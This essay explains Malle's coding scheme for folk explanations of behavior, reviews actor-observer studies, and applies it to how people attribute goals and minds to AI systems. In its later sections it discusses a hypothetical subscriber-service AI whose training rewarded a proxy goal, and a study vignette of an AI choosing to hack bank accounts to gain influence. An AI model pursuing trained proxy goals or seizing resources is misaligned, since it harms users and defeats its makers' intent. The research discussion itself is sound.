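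People explain unintentional behavior by its causes. They explain intentional behavior mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the agent based the decision to act. Someone who gives a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it and that it made the action sensible from the agent's point of view.

A causal-history explanation cites something that led to a person's reasons, such as personality, upbringing or culture. Someone who says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy means that laziness led to whatever reasons Kim had, not that Kim thought, "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote." People give an enabling-factor explanation when they take a person's intention for granted and explain how the person managed to carry it out, as when they say that Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee.

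Suppose Anne drove above the speed limit. Speakers could explain this in all four ways:

| "Anne drove above the speed limit because…" | Kind of explanation | What the speaker assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "she didn't look at her speedometer" | Cause | Anne didn't mean to speed |
| "her presentation was starting soon" | Reason | Anne thought of this and chose to speed because of it |
| "she grew up in a family of reckless drivers" | Causal history | Anne had some reason to speed, and her upbringing helps to explain it |
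| "her brother had lent her a fast car" | Enabling factor | Anne was trying to go fast, and the car let her |

In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, Malle (2000) has coders ask up to three questions about each explanation of a behavior, such as Anne's speeding. The first is whether the speaker sees the behavior as intentional. If not, as with the explanation that mentions the speedometer, the explanation is a cause. If so, coders ask whether it explains why Anne meant to speed or only how she was able to. Her brother's car explains only how she was able to, so it is an enabling factor. If the explanation gives a why, coders ask whether Anne had it in mind when she decided to speed. Her presentation is a reason because she was thinking about it, while her family is a causal history because she probably wasn't.

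Coders can check whether an explanation is a reason by rewording it with "that was her reason for choosing to." "Her presentation was starting soon, and that was her reason for choosing to speed" makes sense, but "Anne ate too many cherries, and that was her reason for choosing to have ..." does not. The same explanation can fall into different categories depending on the action. "Because she was hungry" is a reason if Anne stole a pound of peaches. If she invited Ben to lunch, the same words normally give a causal history, since hunger doesn't explain why she wanted Ben there.

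In a 1999 article, Malle showed that people reliably distinguish reasons from causal histories. One example was Ian, who chose to work 14 hours a day. Wanting more money or having a project due would be reasons for his choice, while being driven to achieve or living where long hours are the norm would be causal histories. A later study showed that awareness matters to the distinction. People found it meaningless to say both that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room and that she didn't know he had helped.

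Some psychologists do not treat reasons as a separate kind of explanation. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, propose seven categories that include goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions. They treat a goal as one type of cause among others, so a goal and a bad mood could compete as causal explanations of the same outburst. On Malle's account, the bad mood may explain why the person had the goal.

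### What people count as intentional

The coding depends on whether the speaker sees the behavior as intentional. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes how Malle and Knobe asked 159 students to define what it means to do something intentionally. Excluding synonyms such as "on purpose", 96 percent of the definitions involved a desire for an outcome, a belief about what the action would lead to, an intention to act, or awareness of what one is doing.

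People may have views about physical causes that they leave out when they define intentional action. Few if any of the students said that a physical cause makes an action unintentional, which suggests that they didn't have one in mind. But they also left out skill, which turned out to matter a great deal. In another study, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin and, in some versions, wants it to land on tails. When he wanted tails, 76 percent said he made the coin land on tails intentionally if he could almost always get the side he wanted, but only 3 percent said so if he could do no better than chance.

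### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Psychologists long believed that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their dispositions. Malle reviewed 173 studies and found that the average difference was close to zero. One problem is that situations can enter an explanation in two ways. "She yelled at him because he broke the window" and "she yelled at him because it was so hot outside" both mention the situation. The broken window was her reason for yelling, while the heat was part of the causal history.

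Malle and colleagues therefore compared how often people give reasons and causal histories for their own behavior (as actors) and for other people's (as observers). In one study, 139 students recalled behavior they had recently tried to explain. In another, 221 students explained behavior from a fixed list, such as telling a lie or giving money to charity, so that actors and observers explained the same kinds of behavior. To capture spontaneous explanations, the researchers recorded 76 students in conversation and searched for words such as "because" and "so that". In two further studies, observers listened to a recording of a stranger describing a conflict or telling a personal story, and explained the behavior the stranger had explained.

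| What people explained | Reasons: actors | Reasons: observers | Causal histories: actors | Causal histories: observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled behavior | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Behavior from a list | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Behavior mentioned in conversation | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Surprising or puzzling actions | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Behavior in a conflict | 1.82 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
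| Behavior in a personal story | 1.79 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

Each figure is the average number of explanations given for an intentional action. In the last three rows, the observers were strangers to the actor. In every study, actors gave more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers did. Across these six studies and three others, the difference averaged 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large for social psychology. The data again did not support the old hypothesis about situations and dispositions.

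Observers seem to replace reasons with causal histories. In four of the six studies, the combined total of reasons and causal histories was nearly the same for actors and observers, differing by less than 0.2. If people usually stop after one or two explanations, each causal history they give takes the place of a reason. This competition affects which explanations people mention, and it could occur even if everyone believed both.

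Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain why observers give fewer reasons, since knowing the person well made little difference. In the study of conflicts, people explained the behavior of a friend, parent or partner with an average of 1.45 reasons and 0.62 causal histories. Strangers who explained the same behavior gave 1.47 and 0.59. Malle and colleagues suggest that people who know someone well learn about both their reasons and their background, so the balance between the two stays the same. Close observers did give more beliefs and fewer desires as reasons than strangers did, so they were using what they knew.

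### Omission and disbelief

The study of personal stories comes closest to showing why observers leave out reasons. An assistant asked students why they had done certain things in their own stories, and asked the same questions of other students who had listened to a recording. The researchers told about half of the students to make the person in the story look as good as possible. Observers given this instruction offered 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 among other observers. The number of causal histories hardly differed between the two groups (0.83 compared with 0.93).

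So observers can come up with many more reasons than they usually mention, without giving up causal histories. If they normally left out reasons because they thought there were none, a wish to flatter a stranger probably wouldn't have had this effect. Observers who were trying to flatter also used more phrases such as "I guess" and "maybe", mostly when giving reasons. This suggests they were working out what the person might have been thinking, which observers ordinarily don't bother to do.

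The study had only 14 pairs of actors and observers with the instruction and 15 without it, and the shift in observers' balance of reasons and causal histories fell just short of statistical significance. Some flatterers may also have offered reasons they didn't believe. The study gives clearer evidence that people can add reasons without dropping causal histories than that they can add causal histories without dropping reasons. To test the second claim, an experimenter would have to get people to think about someone's upbringing or character, then see whether they mention fewer reasons or start to doubt them.

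Observers can also doubt that a person's belief is true while accepting that it was her reason for acting. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002), compare "she is taking an umbrella because it's going to rain" with "she is taking an umbrella because she thinks it's going to rain". A speaker who adds "she thinks" may doubt that it will rain, but has no doubt about why she took the umbrella. In the studies of actors and observers, observers were more likely to add such words. A researcher who counted these words as signs of disbelief would need to distinguish doubt about the belief from doubt about the explanation.

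### Does a causal history make someone seem less responsible?

Knobe and Malle imagine a woman explaining why she cleaned her desk. She could say that her parents always made her keep things organized, that she is compulsively neat, or that she thought a clean desk would help her study. They argue that the last explanation makes her seem free and in control, while the other two make her seem driven by forces she didn't choose. If so, people who want to look rational should prefer to explain their actions with reasons.

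There is some evidence that people cite more beliefs as reasons for their actions when they want to appear rational. In a study from 2000 that Malle and colleagues describe, people who were trying to appear rational gave an average of 1.1 beliefs when explaining their own actions, compared with 0.8 among people who weren't. They gave slightly fewer desires (0.4 compared with 0.5). Beliefs draw attention to the person's thinking, while desires draw attention to what the person wants or lacks.

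These figures concern the impression speakers try to make, not what listeners conclude. The McGill clinicians who put more weight on biology held patients less responsible, but they were rating explanations themselves, not hearing one from someone else. Biology also differs from upbringing or character, and some character traits may increase blame. For example, a boy who says his mother punished him because she is a tyrant isn't excusing her.

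A better experiment would describe the same action to three groups. The first would hear only that the woman is compulsively neat, the second only that she thought a clean desk would help her study, and the third would hear both. If only the first group judged her less deliberate than the second did, the causal history would have lowered their judgment simply because it left out her reason. If the third group also judged her less deliberate, the causal history would have reduced the weight they gave to a reason they knew about.

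### Explaining groups

A speaker explaining a group's action may have no single reason to give. According to Malle and colleagues, O'Laughlin and Malle (2002) found systematic differences between explanations of groups and of individuals, so the study of conversations left out the few explanations about groups. Waytz (2011) cites that work as part of the evidence that people attribute more of a mind to a group when it is cohesive or its members act together.

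Malle's theory suggests why it should matter whether people act together. A committee that meets and votes to close a library can have a reason, such as saving money. But if thousands of people in a city each decide not to vote, they may have thousands of different reasons. To explain all these decisions at once, a speaker has to cite something the people share, such as growing up where hardly anyone talks about politics. The speaker can leave out their individual reasons without doubting that each person had some.

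### Can a causal history compete with a reason?

In the theory, a causal history complements a reason by helping to explain why the agent had it. People sometimes give both, as when someone says that Anne invited Ben to lunch because she is outgoing and wanted to talk to him. Her being outgoing helps to explain why she wanted to talk. Malle tells coders that whenever they record a causal history, the agent must also have had a reason, even if the speaker doesn't mention it.

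This is a rule for coders, though, and speakers may not always think that way. The coding manual classifies "he couldn't control himself" as a causal history when it explains why a man intentionally ate all the chocolate. Someone who says this may doubt that the man really chose to eat it. If the coder treats the eating as intentional, the count doesn't record that doubt. The coding therefore shows well which explanations people give, but it can't show that people who give a causal history always believe there was a reason.

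A causal history can also cast doubt on a particular reason. In one of Knobe and Malle's examples, Jessie's punishment of her son can be explained by her belief that he broke a window or by her being a tyrant. Both explanations can be true if being a tyrant makes her quick to punish him for things like broken windows. But her son may think she would have punished him that evening whatever he had done, and that the window was an excuse. Her tyranny is then a rival source of the punishment, as the tractors were a rival source of the bare strip in the field. He may still think she acted for a reason, and that her real reason was to show him who was in charge.

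### Why a causal history is not a mechanism

A causal history is not a mechanism, so these studies can't simply be read as evidence about mechanism and purpose. The explanation that Ian works long hours because of a cultural norm includes no parts or process, and the norm affects him by giving him reasons to work. A causal history is most like an etiological mechanism, since both concern how something came about, but it usually includes just one influence and leaves out the steps between that influence and the action.

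Cause explanations seem closer to mechanistic ones, and Malle calls them "mechanical", meaning that the cause produces the behavior without the agent's intention, whether or not anyone can say how. Sunny weather counts as a mechanical cause of Anne's good mood, and low self-esteem as one of her feeling bad. Such a cause and a reason compete in the strictest sense, because the same behavior can't be both unintentional and chosen for a reason.

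Suppose Anne claps at a concert because other people are clapping. If she noticed them and decided to join in, their clapping is part of her reason. If their clapping triggered hers without her noticing, coders count it as a cause. A listener who assumed that Anne decided to clap, and then learned that she did it automatically, would be right to give up the reason, because she made no decision.

An explanation that cites the brain could fall into any of the three categories other than reasons. Suppose a neuroscientist says that Anne clapped because cells in her brain fired. If the firing carried out her decision to clap, it is most like an enabling factor. If it gave her the desire to clap, it belongs to the causal history. If it moved her hands without any decision, it is a cause. Only this last claim contradicts the explanation that she clapped because she enjoyed the music. As Goldman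 argued against Malcolm, activity in the nerves can be sufficient for an action that still depends on a desire.

The studies of actors and observers can't show which of these meanings people would hear, because no participants learned how a brain produces behavior. They do show how often people mention the mind. Of all the explanations that Malle and colleagues coded, including those of unintentional behavior, 44 percent were reasons, another 23 percent cited mental states as causes or causal histories, and only 5 percent cited stable personality traits. The coding can't show how often people mention bodily mechanisms, because it groups emotions with physiological states.

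Researchers have since used this coding for explanations of robots, and they could also use it to test whether mechanisms displace reasons for human actions. An experimenter could describe the brain activity behind an action to some people but not others, then ask everyone to explain the action and say whether it was intentional. If people who had learned about the brain activity gave fewer reasons but still called the action intentional, they would probably have changed only what they mentioned. If they stopped calling it intentional, learning about the mechanism would have made them doubt that the person acted for a reason.

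## What happens when people learn how an AI system works

Malle's coding scheme also works for robots and other AI systems, but "What is it for?" can mean three things when asked about such a system. Suppose a magazine publisher uses an AI system to answer messages from subscribers. The publisher wants it to settle questions quickly, which is the purpose its makers intended. To train it, developers had it write many replies and adjusted its network, a huge set of numerical connections, so that it wrote more replies like those after which subscribers stayed. They chose this measure because renewals are easy to count. Training therefore rewarded keeping subscribers. The trained system may also pursue a goal, meaning that it changes what it does to reach the same result, as Romeo does. That goal may be to keep subscribers, or to get something that usually went along with this in training, such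 as a friendly last message. The system may also have no goal.

The system has a purpose its makers gave it, as an alarm clock does, while the behavior that training rewarded is more like a biological function. Under Wright's condition, part of the network is for keeping subscribers if it is there because it helped to keep them. This can be true even if the system has no goals, just as a fawn's spots are for hiding although they have none.

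The publisher's plans show what the makers intended, and the training records show what the developers rewarded. Finding out whether the trained system pursues anything requires studying the system itself. Learning that it multiplies numbers doesn't help answer any of these three questions, because every network of this kind does that, whatever it is for.

### Teaching people how language models work

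Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether learning how a system works makes people attribute less of a mind to it, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch no video or one of three short videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The videos followed Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained that a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the", for example, it might choose "beach" or "mountains" from the most probable words. The "tool" video described what the models are useful for. The "companion" video said that talking to one is like talking to a close friend who cares about you.

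Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how capable the models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The ratings averaged 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups. Calculated from the published averages, the figure for the machine and tool groups together is about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for people who saw no video. So hearing how the models work hardly lowered the ratings, if at all. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to another 604 people and found the same pattern for ten of the capacities.

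Of the capacities on the list, having intentions is the closest to having goals, but its ratings had little room to fall. The researchers grouped it with emotional capacities, which averaged only 1.62 among people who had not seen the companion video. Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.47 and had much more room to fall, but the machine video did not reliably lower those either. However, someone can think that a system remembers things without thinking that it wants anything, so the cognitive result may not apply to goals.

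The machine video may also have been a weak test. It explained how the models work in general, rather than anything a particular model had done, and it compared part of the process to a person who "pays attention" to clues. Nobody watched both the machine video and the companion video, so the study can't show whether explaining next-word prediction would undo the impression of a caring friend.

The machine video's explanation of how the models work barely changed the capacities people attributed to them, but it made people more careful with bad answers. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, and half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 percent across all groups. They agreed with consistent answers about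 as often as everyone else.

The machine video described a mechanism and also used mechanical language. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of language alone in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They had 718 American adults read one of two versions of an article about language models or recommendation systems. The versions had the same content, but one said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said "the mechanisms behind them". Which version people read made little or no difference to their views on several questions, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans will lose control of it. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views did shift, so the questions could detect a change. But the study did not ask participants what goals or mental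 states they thought the systems had.

Some explanations may even make a system seem more intelligent. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites evidence that people rate an AI agent as more intelligent when it is more transparent, and predicts that they will also rate an assistant as more intelligent when it gives a rationale for its output. A rationale gives reasons for an answer, much as a person would when defending a choice, rather than describing the mechanism that produced it. It may therefore suggest a mind more strongly than an account of word probabilities does.

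### People who build their own companions

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) studied people who knew more about their AI systems than a five-minute video can teach. The researchers interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding memory, tools and timers to an existing language model. Nine of them described their companions as romantic partners. The researchers found that the women understood the mechanisms they had set up and still experienced the companions as making choices of their own.

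One woman had programmed her AI companion to wake at scheduled times. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, and after one wake-up the companion searched the school's website without being asked. She was moved, and when the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said that "waking him up was programmed" but what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

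The timer explains only why the companion became active, not why it looked up that school, which she explained by citing a goal. Her answer therefore doesn't show that a mechanistic explanation failed to displace a purpose-based one. To test whether her view of the search would change, someone would have to tell her how the language model selected the school.

Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects, and one of them, dylan-heartbeat, shows how learning the mechanism could weaken this kind of attribution. A timer activates the model, and the program sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a special marker for silence. A user who gets a message in the afternoon may think the companion wanted to talk. If she learns that the program sends messages by default, she has less reason to think so. In other programs, the developers'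 own checks can block a message that the model proposes, but the messages that arrive may look the same to the user.

Another woman felt hurt when her companion failed to understand or remember her, but said that "he himself isn't like that". She blamed engineering problems and kept believing in the personality she thought they had interfered with.

These interviews show that some people can understand the technology and still have a strong sense that their AI companion has a mind. They don't show how common this is, or whether the women would have attributed more of a mind to their companions if they had known less. The researchers recruited people who had posted about their companions and kept up a relationship with them, which would have excluded anyone who had looked at the code and lost interest.

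### Experts, users and robots

AI researchers know far more about how these systems work than most people do. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive or feel, while the median member of the public gave 5 percent. But the researchers were less skeptical about the future. Their median estimate of the chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience was 10 percent, compared with 25 percent among the public. This difference would not be expected if knowing the mechanisms simply made people doubt that machines can have minds.

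Most of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but most researchers didn't. Technical knowledge may make people less likely to infer that a system has a mind because it performs well, without making them think that having a mechanism means it can't have one. But the two groups also differ in education, career and what they read, and people who already thought machines could have minds may have been more likely to go into AI research. The survey asked about feeling and perceiving, and a system could pursue a goal without either.

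*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes research that points the other way, in which Americans who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to language models. Familiarity can come from chatting with a model every day, which teaches people little about how it works, and people who think a chatbot is conscious may also use it more. The same article mentions the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His case shows that technical expertise doesn't always prevent such a belief, but one case can't show how often it does.

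People have long explained robots' behavior by mental states while knowing that robots are machines. According to *Too good to be true* (2024), de Graaf and Malle asked people to read descriptions of robots' behavior and explain it in their own words. The explanations suggested that people attribute intentionality to robots as well as to humans. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected from robots mentioned perception, desire or thinking, and very few mentioned feelings or choice. So a person may say that a robot wants something without believing that it chose its action, whereas explaining a human's action by reasons implies that the human chose it. Neither study tested what happens when people learn how the robot works.

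The questionnaire in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* can't test whether mechanistic and purpose-based explanations compete. People moved a slider between a mechanical and a mental description of what a humanoid robot was doing, so they couldn't fully endorse both.

### When the description gives the system autonomy

Other experiments vary what people believe a system can do, rather than how it works. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient led people to attribute more of a mind to it than calling it autonomous did. It also made the AI seem more autonomous, whereas calling it autonomous had less effect on how sentient it seemed. People evidently infer abilities that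 a description doesn't mention, so experimenters who describe a mechanism need to check what else the description leads people to assume.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came closer to separating a system's own goals from those that people give it. In the study's story, an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. In the first version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal, because it infers that money would give it more influence. About 160 people each read one version and rated how much the AI and the user caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

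| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

The AI's rating was much higher when it chose the means, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. Choosing the means may be what makes something seem like an agent. But the hacking was also the only wrongdoing in the story, so people may have been identifying whoever decided to do it.

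In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the chain of events. People saw the developer as an important cause and lowered their rating of the user, but not of the AI. The lower rating of the user is the closest these experiments come to discounting. When the researchers divided the AI into a language model and a component that carries out actions, people saw the component that acts as more of a cause than the language model. But they rated causes and blame, and didn't say what either part was trying to achieve.

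None of these studies isolates how learning the way a network computes affects the goals people attribute to it. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence because they randomly chose who heard about the mechanism, but they asked about mental capacities, not goals. A useful study would explain one specific behavior to some participants, then ask everyone, in separate questions, what the makers wanted, what training rewarded and what the system is trying to do.

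### Can people stop seeing a mind?

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect technical knowledge to have little effect. People normally use language to express beliefs and intentions, so readers take coherent, responsive writing as a sign of both, even when a language model produced it. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing a face in a cloud. They argue that knowing the writer is a computer "may be insufficient" to stop people from responding as though it had a human-like mind.

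Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religious belief, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people see agents where there are none. An animal loses little by mistaking a windblown bush for a predator, but it may die if it fails to recognize a real one. Natural selection should therefore have favored a readiness to see agents. If this readiness operates before people have time to reflect, learning how an AI system works might correct their conclusion about it but not their first impression.

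Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, write that language models can create a strong sense of connection even in users who know they are talking to something artificial. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people went on attributing minds to artificial systems after being told what the systems were. It also cites a review which found that users ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they admit have neither. *Perceived AGI* (2026) makes this persistence a design aim, and proposes that users should still be willing to attribute a mind to a system after learning what mechanism produces the impression.

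However, most of this evidence concerns people who know *that* a system is artificial, not *how* it works. Someone who learns that a voice on the telephone is a machine's still doesn't know how the machine picks its words. A lasting impression is also different from a lasting belief. People who see a face in a cloud don't think that the cloud can see them. One of the women who built companions said that hers felt like a being with a soul even though she knew that AI had no consciousness.

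The kind of mechanism may matter too. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who think that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but not with a modern language model. ELIZA worked mainly by finding keywords and turning the user's own sentences into replies. A user who knows this can see where each reply comes from and no longer needs to think of ELIZA as curious. Jonathan Bennett described this reaction to simple mechanisms. But knowing that a language model predicts the next word doesn't tell a user what it will say, so thinking about what it is trying to do may still help the user predict its replies. Freire and colleagues respond to Cappelen and Dever that models become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance could simply make the illusion stronger.

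The opposing view is that accurate knowledge corrects a mistake. An earlier article, *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, considered the claim that LaMDA was conscious. It argued that models of this type don't meet one prominent theory's conditions for consciousness, and that leading questions produced the model's apparent claims to be conscious. It also urged researchers to stop describing models in human terms, since journalists repeat and exaggerate such descriptions. Freire and colleagues agree that descriptions should rest on how the systems are organized and what they have been shown to do. They can consistently hold both views, because knowledge can be the right basis for a judgment even if it doesn't remove an impression.

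Learning how an AI system works can correct people's belief that it has mental states only if that belief is mistaken. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats it as an open scientific question whether people are right to attribute mental states to AI systems, and warns against ruling out every such attribution in advance. Whether an AI system has goals may depend on the details of its mechanism.

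### Tracing a behavior to its components

Suppose a publisher's system often offers a discount to subscribers who are about to leave, and observers say that it is trying to keep them. Researchers find components in the network that become active just before each offer. When they switch these components off, the offers stop. This shows that the components produce the offers, but it isn't evidence that the system has no goal, just as the nerve activity that moves a man's hand toward his hat isn't evidence that he doesn't want it. To judge whether the system is trying to keep subscribers, the researchers still need to know what activates the components and what the system does when an offer fails.

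They might find that the components respond to the word "cancel". Alternatively, they might find that the components keep track of how likely the subscriber is to leave, and that the system uses this estimate to choose among several replies. Each finding predicts different behavior:

| Situation | Components respond to "cancel" | Components track the chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| "Please cancel the duplicate charge" | Offers a discount | Fixes the charge |
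| "I'm switching to another magazine" | Makes no offer | Offers a discount |
| The publisher has ended all discounts | Tries to offer one anyway | Suggests a cheaper plan or a pause |
| The subscriber says she has decided to stay and won't cancel | Offers a discount | Makes no offer |

If the components respond to the word, observers should stop explaining these offers by saying that the system is trying to keep subscribers, because the word triggers an offer whether or not anyone is leaving. If the components instead track how likely a subscriber is to leave, and the system changes its approach when a discount isn't available, the researchers have found how it pursues that goal. Observers then have more reason than before to attribute the goal to the system, even though they now know how it works.

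Even if the components respond only to the word "cancel", they can still have the function of keeping subscribers. In training, people who wrote "cancel" were usually about to leave, and the discount often changed their minds. Training strengthened the components because they had this effect. They still respond to the word when it no longer means that someone is leaving. An observer can correctly say that the components are there to keep subscribers, but not that the system is trying to keep them. Neither finding changes the publisher's aim, which was to settle questions quickly.

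Real systems would rarely divide so neatly. The system gets all its information about a subscriber from text, so even components that track the chance of leaving must rely on words. The important differences are how many different signs those components respond to and whether the system can change its approach. A system that had learned fifty phrases and a fixed reply to each might pass all the tests in the table and still fail when a subscriber said in an unusual way that she was leaving. Finding a simple trigger for the discounts also doesn't show that the system has no goals, because it may use other parts of the network to pursue one in other conversations.

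The components might also track something the observers hadn't considered, such as whether the subscriber will end the conversation with a friendly message. This usually goes along with keeping her, so the researchers would need a case in which she would send a friendly message only if the system let her leave. They could have someone write that she has decided to leave and would be grateful for a quick cancellation. If the system cancels her subscription at once, and does the same whenever letting people go would please them, the observers were right that it was trying to achieve something but wrong that it was trying to keep subscribers.
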